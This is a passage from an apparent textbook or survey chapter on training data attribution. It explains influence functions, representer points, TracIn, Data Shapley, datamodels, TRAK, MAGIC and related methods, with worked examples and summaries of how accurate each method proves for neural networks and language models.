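The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression meets this condition, and for a classifier of the digits 0 to 9 the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. Neural networks do not meet it, because their training often stops before a minimum and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang therefore add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the approximation curves upwards in every direction.

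Koh and Liang (2017) tested influence functions on a convolutional network that had not converged. For one misclassified image, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and retrained the network from its existing parameters. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on the misclassified image had a correlation of 0.86. This is strong evidence for a network of that size, 2,616 parameters, but the test covered only the training images with the largest predicted influence. Later researchers have disputed how far the result applies to large networks.

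In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was a support vector machine that compares raw pixels, and the other was the Inception network with only its last layer retrained. Both recognised the same test photograph of a fish, but in very different ways. For the support vector machine, a training photograph's influence faded with its pixel distance from the test photograph, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, and some of the other most helpful images were of dogs.

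In the hospital experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately introduced a fault into the training data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

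The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. Koh and Liang then calculated how much each training example influenced the prediction for one misclassified child. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards its mistake, and the one who had not pushed it towards the correct prediction. A variant of the formula, which estimates the effect of changing a training example's features, showed that the child indicator accounted for much of this influence.

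Raw coefficients are a weak baseline, however. A SHAP score also accounts for how far the patient's value is from the average, and because almost nobody in the training data was a child, the indicator would probably have ranked higher among this patient's SHAP scores. But a feature score could not have shown that the coefficient was based on four people, which an engineer needs to know to fix the data.

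Koh and Liang also used influence to find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked every email by its influence on its own loss, which later papers call self-influence. In the four-number example, the self-influence of *x* is ¼(4 − *x*)², which is 9 for the outlier and at most 2.25 for the others. A simulated inspector found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in this order than by checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

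An attacker can use the same calculation to alter a training image so that the model fails on a chosen test image. By changing one of the 1,800 dog and fish photographs in ways too small to see, Koh and Liang flipped Inception's prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that it had classified correctly. With 10 altered photographs, they flipped all but one. They attacked each test image separately and retrained only the last layer, so the result doesn't show that a few examples matter this much in networks generally.

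### Influence compared with highlighted words

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov tested the formula on two versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model. One predicted whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether one sentence followed from another, a task called natural language inference. They trained only the last four layers of each version, on 10,000 examples.

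In one study, researchers measured influence on the loss for the label that the model had predicted, whether or not it was right. A lender would also have to use the predicted label for a refused applicant, since nobody knows whether she would have repaid the loan. For each test case, the researchers removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model and measured the change in its confidence.

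| Training examples removed | Film reviews | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most negative influence | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Chosen at random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Removing the examples with the most positive influence lowered confidence much more than removing random ones, as the formula predicts. Removing examples with negative influence had a weaker effect, and for film reviews it was too small to distinguish from zero. Each removal took out 1,000 examples, so the test supports the broad ordering but cannot show whether the individual examples at the top belong there.

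Han and colleagues then compared influence with saliency, which scores each word using the gradient of the loss. For film reviews, the two methods agreed. Training reviews that contained the test review's most salient word tended to have more influence, and deleting that word changed the list of influential reviews more than deleting a word of median or negative saliency. In natural language inference, both patterns reversed.

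One of their test cases shows why single words may explain little in that task. The model had to decide whether "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", and it correctly answered yes. The most influential training pairs were about other subjects. One pair was the same sentence twice, and in others the second sentence reused or reordered words from the first. The model may therefore have relied on shared words without learning how active and passive sentences relate.

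To measure this across many cases, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence against its share of repeated words and fitted a curve. The curve bends upwards at both ends if the most helpful and the most harmful pairs both share many words. The bend was about five times as strong for sentences designed to trigger reliance on word overlap as for ordinary sentences. It was the same whether the model had answered yes or no, so the model was apparently sensitive to the overlap even when it answered no. Han and colleagues caution that a pattern among influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. Each explanation took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, even with this small training set.

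### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide a network's output among its training examples, much as SHAP divides a prediction among features. The method concerns the last layer, which multiplies a list of numbers **f** from the layer below by a matrix of weights, Θ₁. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖Θ₁‖² on large weights, and that the gradient has reached zero. Setting the gradient with respect to Θ₁ to zero gives

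$$\Theta_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{f}_i^{\top}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

where Φ is the layer's output before the final conversion to probabilities. Multiplying by the test case's own list **f**ₜ gives its output as a sum over the training examples:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{f}_i^{\top}\mathbf{f}_t$$

Each term is a representer value. It is large when the training example resembles the test case in the last hidden layer and the loss is sensitive to the model's output for that training example. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive values excitatory, because they raise the score of a class, and examples with negative values inhibitory, because they lower it.

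In the four-number example, the representer values depend on the penalty. With λ = 0.125, the estimate falls from 4 to 3.2, and the representer values of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −2.2, −1.2, −0.2 and 6.8, which sum to 3.2. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 2 and the values are −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 2. The training value 3 changes from inhibitory to excitatory, although the data and the loss are the same.

Few existing networks meet the conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer of such a network, with the penalty, to imitate its original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the retrained network's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's. The retraining took seven seconds, after which each explanation took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. For more than 30% of the test photographs, Koh and Liang's formula gave every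 training example zero influence, because the loss is nearly flat where a model is very confident. Representer values did not vanish in this way because they come from the network's activations.

In one case, Yeh and colleagues used inhibitory examples to find a fault in the training data. A network had misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training photographs were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each showed an antelope next to a larger animal and was labeled with the larger animal's name, such as "zebra" or "elephant", so the network had learned to suppress "antelope" in such scenes.

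Representer points are fast to compute because they use only the representation at the final layer. Madsen and colleagues contrast this with influence functions, which can use the entire model. They also suggest that the representer method could count as intrinsic, since it needs a model with a penalised last layer. If the lender has to retrain that layer, the explanation strictly applies to the retrained model, not the one that refused the applicant.

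### TracIn: following the training steps

Influence functions and representer points both assume that training ended at a point where the gradient is zero. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, object that modern networks rarely get close to such a point. Their method, TracIn, follows what happened during training. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters *w* a little for each training example *z*, by subtracting the gradient multiplied by a step size η:

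$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\nabla L(w_t, z)$$

A small training step on an example *z* reduces the loss on a test case *z*′ by approximately the step size times the dot product of their loss gradients. The influence of *z* on *z*′ is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used *z*. If the reductions were exact, the influences of all the training examples would sum to the total fall in the test loss from the start of training to the end.

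Recording every step would be impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers routinely save during training:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(w_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla L(w_{t_i},z')$$

Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Their scoring formula contains no Hessian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

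In the example of the four numbers, TracIn's scores depend heavily on the checkpoints. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and rises to 4, the step size is 0.1, and checkpoints are saved at those two points. At 0, the value 10 scores +1.0, because pushing the estimate upwards brings it closer to the test value of 1. At 4, it scores −1.8, because the estimate is now too high. Its total is −0.8, while the training value 1 scores 0.1 and 0.9, a total of 1.0. With these checkpoints, the 1 is therefore the most influential example, not the outlier. Neither ranking is a mistake, because leave-one-out influence measures how the finished model would differ without one value, while TracIn measures each value's contribution along the path that training took.

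The two approaches also differ when the data contains duplicates. Removing one of two identical loan records may have almost no effect on the prediction, even if the pair together determined it, because the other record remains. TracIn instead credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

Garima and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, using only the last layer for each. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the most plausible wrong answer and ranked all the images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for the other two methods. TracIn also did best on handwritten digits. This is useful for cleaning datasets, but it does not show that the scores predict the effect of retraining without particular examples. Wrongly labelled images produce unusually large gradients,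 so a method could find them without estimating influence well.

Training examples that the model misclassifies also tend to have large gradients, so they can appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated test cases. Garima and colleagues removed these examples from the lists in their text and photograph examples to make the patterns clearer. After this filtering, the opponents of an article about Manuel Azaña, the Spanish president, were articles about artists who had also been politicians or came from political families. For a photograph of a chameleon, the opponents included a similar lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. An insurance company that tried influence functions had a similar problem with outliers.

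### Data Shapley: averaging over every possible dataset

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply the Shapley value to training examples instead of features. The players are the examples, and the payoff *V*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained on the subset *S*. An example's value comes from the same formula as a feature's SHAP score, with *V* in place of *v* and the full training set in place of the set of features. They prove that only this formula, up to a constant factor, meets three fairness conditions. An example that never changes the performance gets zero, two examples with the same effect on every subset get the same value, and if the performance is a sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those scores. Because of the third condition, the method can also value examples by their effect on a single test case.

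Suppose a training set has only two identical records. A model trained on either one alone classifies a test case correctly, but with no data the model fails. Leave-one-out gives each record a value of zero because the other remains in the training set, while the Shapley formula gives each record one half.

Calculating exact Data Shapley values would require training a model on every subset of the examples, and the number of subsets doubles with each new example. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the examples one at a time in random order, retraining the model and recording the change in performance after each addition. They stop when performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, then repeat with new orders. In tests on three datasets with wrong labels, Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest inspections, while leave-one-out values did little better than random checking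 for two of the three models. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), Data Shapley is increasingly accepted as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

### What each method needs

All four methods need the training data, so a lender that deletes old loan records can no longer explain its model this way.

| Method | Also needs | Main assumption |
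|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Gradients and Hessian-vector products for the final model | Training reached a minimum |
| Representer points | The last hidden layer's output for every example | A penalised last layer whose gradient is zero |
| TracIn | Gradients at several saved checkpoints | Small steps of gradient descent |
| Data Shapley | The training procedure, a test set and many retraining runs | Random orders represent all the subsets well enough |

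An outside auditor can produce an anchor or a LIME explanation, because both require only the ability to query the model. The influence methods require access that usually only the developer has, so the refused applicant could not check the result herself. The lender might also be unable to show her the most influential examples, because they are other people's loan records.

The choice of method also depends on the kind of model. The Lending Club model that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with anchors consisted of 400 decision trees. Trees split the data at fixed thresholds, so their loss is not a smooth function of their structure and the gradient formulas do not apply to them directly. Data Shapley would work because it treats the training procedure as a black box, but it would have to retrain all 400 trees each time it added a training example, in every random order.

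## How accurate are influence estimates for neural networks and language models?

Koh and Liang's best evidence that influence functions work for neural networks came from a network with only 2,616 parameters. Current image classifiers have millions of parameters and language models have billions, so later researchers tested whether the estimates still match the results of retraining the model.

### Depth, width and weight decay

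*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. The experiments began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, because its networks are small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. The preferred measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the training examples identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

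For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the correlation was 0.97. Without the penalty, it was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. Estimates were also less accurate for deeper networks, with particularly large errors beyond five layers. Basu and colleagues partly attribute this to the loss, which curves more sharply in deeper networks and so departs faster from the formula's straight-line approximation.

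For each image classifier, they then took the test image with the highest loss and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, continuing training briefly from the existing parameters after each removal. The table lists the rank correlations, with the shallowest network first.

| Network | Digits, with weight decay | Digits, without | CIFAR-10 photographs, with weight decay | CIFAR-10 photographs, without |
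|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement fell as networks got deeper on both datasets. Weight decay does not reliably improve agreement, since three of the five networks for photographs did better without it. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and also concluded that regularisation does not always help.

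Each figure in the table comes from a single test image, but for the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image. It also fell significantly when Basu and colleagues used training images from the 30th percentile of influence instead of the most influential ones. In a small network, the few examples at the top of the list are therefore more trustworthy than the rest of the ranking.

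Their largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a ResNet-50 of 25.5 million parameters. For two test photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was not a reliable check on the estimates. When they trained the network for two more passes over the full dataset, without removing anything, the loss on one of the two photographs fell by 0.679. Shifts of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million, so the low correlations may reflect bad estimates, noise in the retraining or both. They suggested removing groups of examples instead.

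### What influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, also found that influence estimates match retraining poorly in neural networks. They argue that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question, and they trace the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining from scratch starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. A neural network can have many equally good minima, so the two may finish far apart.
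- The damping that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the parameters near their old values.
- Training often stops before the minimum, so retraining without an example also continues the unfinished training.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The program solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

In every neural network they tested, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that already includes those three and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let *θˢ* be the parameters when training stopped. The PBRF for removing an example *z* is

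$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

where *D<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the output for training example *i* has moved from its old value. For common losses, the first term amounts to the training error on a dataset in which the model's own predictions have replaced the labels. The second term cancels the loss on *z*, with ε = 1/*n* for a full removal, and the third is the damping. The result is a model that has unlearned one example while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

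The earlier example, in which the model is a single number trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows the difference. Suppose training stops early, when the estimate has reached 3 instead of 4, and there is no damping.

| Removed value | Influence formula | PBRF | Retraining to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.33 |

Retraining without the value 3 moves the estimate from 3 to 4.33, but continuing to train on all four values would have moved it to 4 anyway. The formula and the PBRF leave the estimate at 3, because the model already fits this value exactly and its loss gradient is therefore zero. This is arguably the better answer for someone who wants to know how the value 3 affected the existing model.

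Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples from a set of handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared the changes in test loss. The table gives Pearson correlations, which depend on the sizes of the changes as well as their order.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
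| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals is a small sample, and the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52 for LeNet, but the columns differ greatly. In a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, unfinished training contributed most to the mismatch. The experiments did not show the strong effect of depth that Basu and colleagues reported, and the error from the straight-line approximation shrank in wider networks.

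The two groups agree on the measurements but disagree about which question a user is asking. An engineer looking for mislabelled records only needs to find examples that affect the model in unusual ways, and the PBRF is enough for that. The refused loan applicant may want to know whether the lender would have approved her if it had never collected certain records. That question is about retraining, and a high correlation with the PBRF does not answer it. The PBRF also includes most of the formula's simplifications, so agreement with it shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that it gives the explanation a person wanted.

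### Outliers and groups

Influence functions share TracIn's problem with badly fitted training examples, which can turn up in the explanations of many unrelated predictions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed a correction in 2020 called relative influence, or RelatIF. One version divides an example's influence on the test case by the size of its effect on all the parameters:

$$\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)}{\|H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)\|}$$

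Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss on a test case depends only on the first, rising by 1 for each unit. Removing an unusual loan record would move the parameters by (3, 10), and removing an ordinary one would move them by (2, 0). The unusual record has more influence on the test loss, 3 compared with 2. Relative influence divides each figure by the length of the parameter change, so the unusual record scores only 0.29, because most of its effect is on the second parameter, while the ordinary record scores 1. Ranking by relative influence favours examples that bear specifically on this case, but it no longer shows which record's removal would change the loss most.

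Influence is harder to estimate for groups of examples, because the formula adds up the members' separate effects and can miss their combined effect, as with two identical loan records. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data. Basu, You and Feizi's second-order formula corrects part of this error. *Groups Don't Move as One*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, compares group estimates with the PBRF instead of with retrained models, so its results don't show whether a lender could rely on the estimates to predict a retrained model.

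### From single removals to random subsets

Removing a group of training examples has the advantage that the effect is large enough to measure. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used this in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a different random half of the 50,000 training images, and recorded how confidently each network classified every test image. For each test image, they then fitted a weighted sum, called a datamodel, that predicts this confidence from which training images were present. A large positive weight means that networks tend to do better on the test image when that training image is included. A penalty in the fit pushes most of the weights to zero.

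Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 a day, so the 300,000 networks took about a week. The same networks were used for all the test images, so they did not have to be retrained for each one. For new random halves of the data, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results, once those results were averaged over the randomness of training.

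Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to find fragile predictions. They estimate that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images would make the network's prediction wrong. Mislabeling 35 images, instead of removing them, is enough. For the refused applicant, the corresponding explanation would be a set of past loans without which the model would have approved her.

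The datamodels work also led to the measure that researchers now commonly use to compare attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it for one test case, researchers draw random subsets *S*₁, …, *S<sub>m</sub>* of the training data, train a model on each and record the output *f*(*S<sub>j</sub>*). The attribution method predicts each output without any training, by adding up the effects of the examples left out. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

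$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\bigl([\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_m)],\;[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)]\bigr)$$

Researchers then average it over many test cases. In the example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, there are six ways to keep two of them, and the table gives the loss on a test value of 1 for each. The datamodel is fitted to these six losses, while the influence formula starts from the model trained on all four values.

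| Values kept | Actual loss | Datamodel | Influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.13 | −0.92 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.13 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| 1 and 10 | 10.13 | 11.08 | 6.75 |
| 2 and 10 | 12.50 | 12.58 | 7.50 |
| 3 and 10 | 15.13 | 14.08 | 8.25 |

Both methods put the six subsets in the right order, so both have an LDS of 1. But the influence formula predicts only about half of the largest loss, and the datamodel predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. A high LDS shows that a method orders datasets correctly, but not that the losses it predicts are the right size. The score also reflects the combined effect of all the examples, while an applicant would see only the first few.

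### TRAK

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is out of the question for most models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues presented a cheaper method in *TRAK* (2023) that they found to be 100 to 1,000 times faster than datamodels of similar quality. TRAK calculates a gradient for each training example, as influence functions do, and then shortens it. A network with 10 million parameters has gradients of 10 million numbers, and TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix that reduces it to a few thousand. Random projection of this kind roughly preserves the angles and distances between long lists. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting formula as

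$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

where *φ*(*z*) is the short gradient of the case to explain, Φ is the table of short gradients for all training examples, and *Q* gives more weight to examples that the model fits less well. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian and is small enough to invert. TRAK averages the calculation over several trained models to reduce the effect of random variation in training.

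*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that TRAK may fail to separate influential training points from unrelated ones if the projection is too short. The length needed grows with the number of parameters, so a setting that works for a small network may not work for a large one.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Part of the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining comes from chance. Two networks trained on the same data differ if their starting parameters or the order of their training examples differ, and the data can't explain that difference. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes this source of error by keeping the starting parameters and the order fixed. It predicts how one particular model would have turned out if some of its training examples had been missing.

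It does so by calculating the influence function exactly instead of approximating it with a Hessian. Training is a long series of small updates. Changing an example's weight changes each update that uses the example, and these changes carry through all later updates to the final parameters. The algorithm, called REPLAY, starts from the loss on the test case and works back through the updates, adding up each example's contribution. It stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed. The result, called a metagradient, contains one number per training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single metagradient can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

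Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining models without random subsets of the training data. They compared it with two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, the latter a form of influence function for large models. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, while the existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, and the other two did no better than random guessing. Both stayed below 0.4 in all the tests. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, whereas the other two methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

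These are the strongest results for any attribution method checked by retraining, but they apply to a narrow situation. In the Gemma test, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on instruction data, so the scores don't measure the influence of the much larger body of text from which the model first learned language. Accuracy also declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method still makes a linear prediction. The method requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the examples' weights have regular effects, and many standard procedures are not smooth. A simple workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis there, but this ignores the influence of the data used in those steps. A lender would also have to rerun its training with the original random settings.

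The other restriction is computing time. MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor to explain one CIFAR-10 prediction, three to five times as long as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for that prediction, but their computing time hardly grows with more predictions. MAGIC's grows in proportion, so it becomes the slower method past a hundred or so predictions. A lender using MAGIC to explain 1,000 refusals would need as much computing time as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

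### Influence functions for large language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times to check an estimate is impractical. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They aimed to estimate the PBRF and replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation with no negative curvature.

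Even this matrix is far too large to store, so they approximated it layer by layer with EK-FAC. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million parameters, so its part of the matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC, the simpler form of the method, builds that part from two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Each table has only a million entries, and inverting both gives the inverse of the whole part. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass over the training data.

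With this method, Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. The most influential passages for a small model tend to share words with the text being explained, while those for a larger model are more likely to share its theme. One limitation they found is that a training passage's influence falls to nearly zero if it mentions two key phrases in the opposite order from the text being explained. The researchers reached these findings by reading the retrieved passages and judging whether they made sense. They did not retrain the large models without those passages, so the evidence for the pattern is that it is plausible and consistent across examples.

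Others have asked whether influence functions can find the documents from which a model learned a fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Under the Influence*. Researchers often compare influence methods with BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 uses no information about the model. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it had not yet learned, and BM25 found the relevant training examples better than TracIn did. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 beat TrackStar, a gradient method for language models, at retrieving text that states a fact. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

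Such results are hard to interpret because a document can state a fact without having taught it to the model, and the model may have learned the fact from many places. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that gradient methods beat BM25 on some benchmarks and lose to it on others. Its own benchmark uses fictitious facts, which the model can only have learned from the documents that state them.

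### A test with filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested influence methods in cases where the responsible training sentences were known. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then removed every sentence with a certain property and trained a second model on the rest. If the first model had learned a behaviour that the second had not, the removed sentences must have been responsible. The researchers then checked whether the sentences an influence method ranked highest for that behaviour were among those removed.

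Four of the properties were grammatical. For example, the models had to prefer "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", or "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The fifth was knowledge of facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. For each property, the table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had it, taking the highest result from the three influence methods tested.

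| What the model learned | Sentences with the property in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was the most consistent of the three. TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian, did worst. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, presumably because it could match the word "himself". It equalled the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse than it on everything else.

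Many of the other sentences were still related to the behaviour. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia test mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks like an error. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a correction for outliers that scales every gradient to the same length. Like relative influence, the correction stops large gradients from dominating, but it also gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

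The low figures for facts do not prove that the estimates are wrong. The filter had also removed many sentences with only one of the names, but the researchers counted only sentences with both as hits. After the removal, the second Wikipedia model lost 261 facts that the first one knew, but its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points because it now got other facts right. With Warsaw gone from the data, for example, the model no longer confused it with Prague when asked about the Czech Republic. Testing whether the single-name sentences taught the facts would require removing the retrieved sentences themselves and retraining, which this study did not do.

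For two of the four grammatical properties, the method also worked well only when the researchers compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one and ranked training sentences by the difference. A user who wants to explain an ordinary output has no such pair. The study used only one random seed per model size. Including failed runs, it took 1,730 hours of GPU time, for models far smaller than commercial ones.

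Another approach needs less computation. Because the influence formula is symmetric, one can move the model towards the output and see which training examples it then fits better, instead of calculating how each example would move the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes DABGO, which makes one copy of the model more likely to produce the output and another copy less likely. It then compares each training example's loss under the two copies, which avoids calculating a separate gradient for every example. The paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch.

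### Exact matches in the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a language model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens, for stretches of the model's output that appear there word for word. It does not estimate influence. The search relies on a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each doubling of the data adds about one step, so searching four trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. The system keeps the longest matches and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

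Unlike an influence estimate, a text match can be verified by anyone with the data, but it shows overlap, not causal influence. The model might have produced a common phrase without the displayed document, either because thousands of other documents contain the phrase or because the model combined words it had learned separately. Matching also misses documents that taught the model the same content in different words.

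*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that method on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. Each renamed variable splits the match into shorter fragments, which also appear in many unrelated documents.

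### Tracing unwanted behaviour and choosing data

A developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users has no single test case whose loss captures the problem. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore measures influence on any behaviour that can be written as a differentiable function of the model's parameters, such as the loss on a set of test examples or the strength of a concept in a hidden layer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work from the same year by Kowal and colleagues, in which the usual loss led to training examples about the query's general subject, while a concept-based measure led more directly to examples of the trait itself.

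Influence estimates might also help a developer decide what to train on next. *Small-to-Large Generalization* reports that data influences models consistently across scale. If so, estimates from a small model could guide the training of a large one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by whether they lead to better decisions than simpler criteria that use the same amount of compute. It warns that the examples with the most influence in the past may not be the best ones to train on next. For example, once a model has learned a fact from a document, training on that document again adds little.

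Disagreements between methods matter most when money or blame depends on the estimates, as in proposals to pay authors whose work shaped a model's output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could report only the method that supports their claim.

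## Do rules and examples help people more than feature scores?

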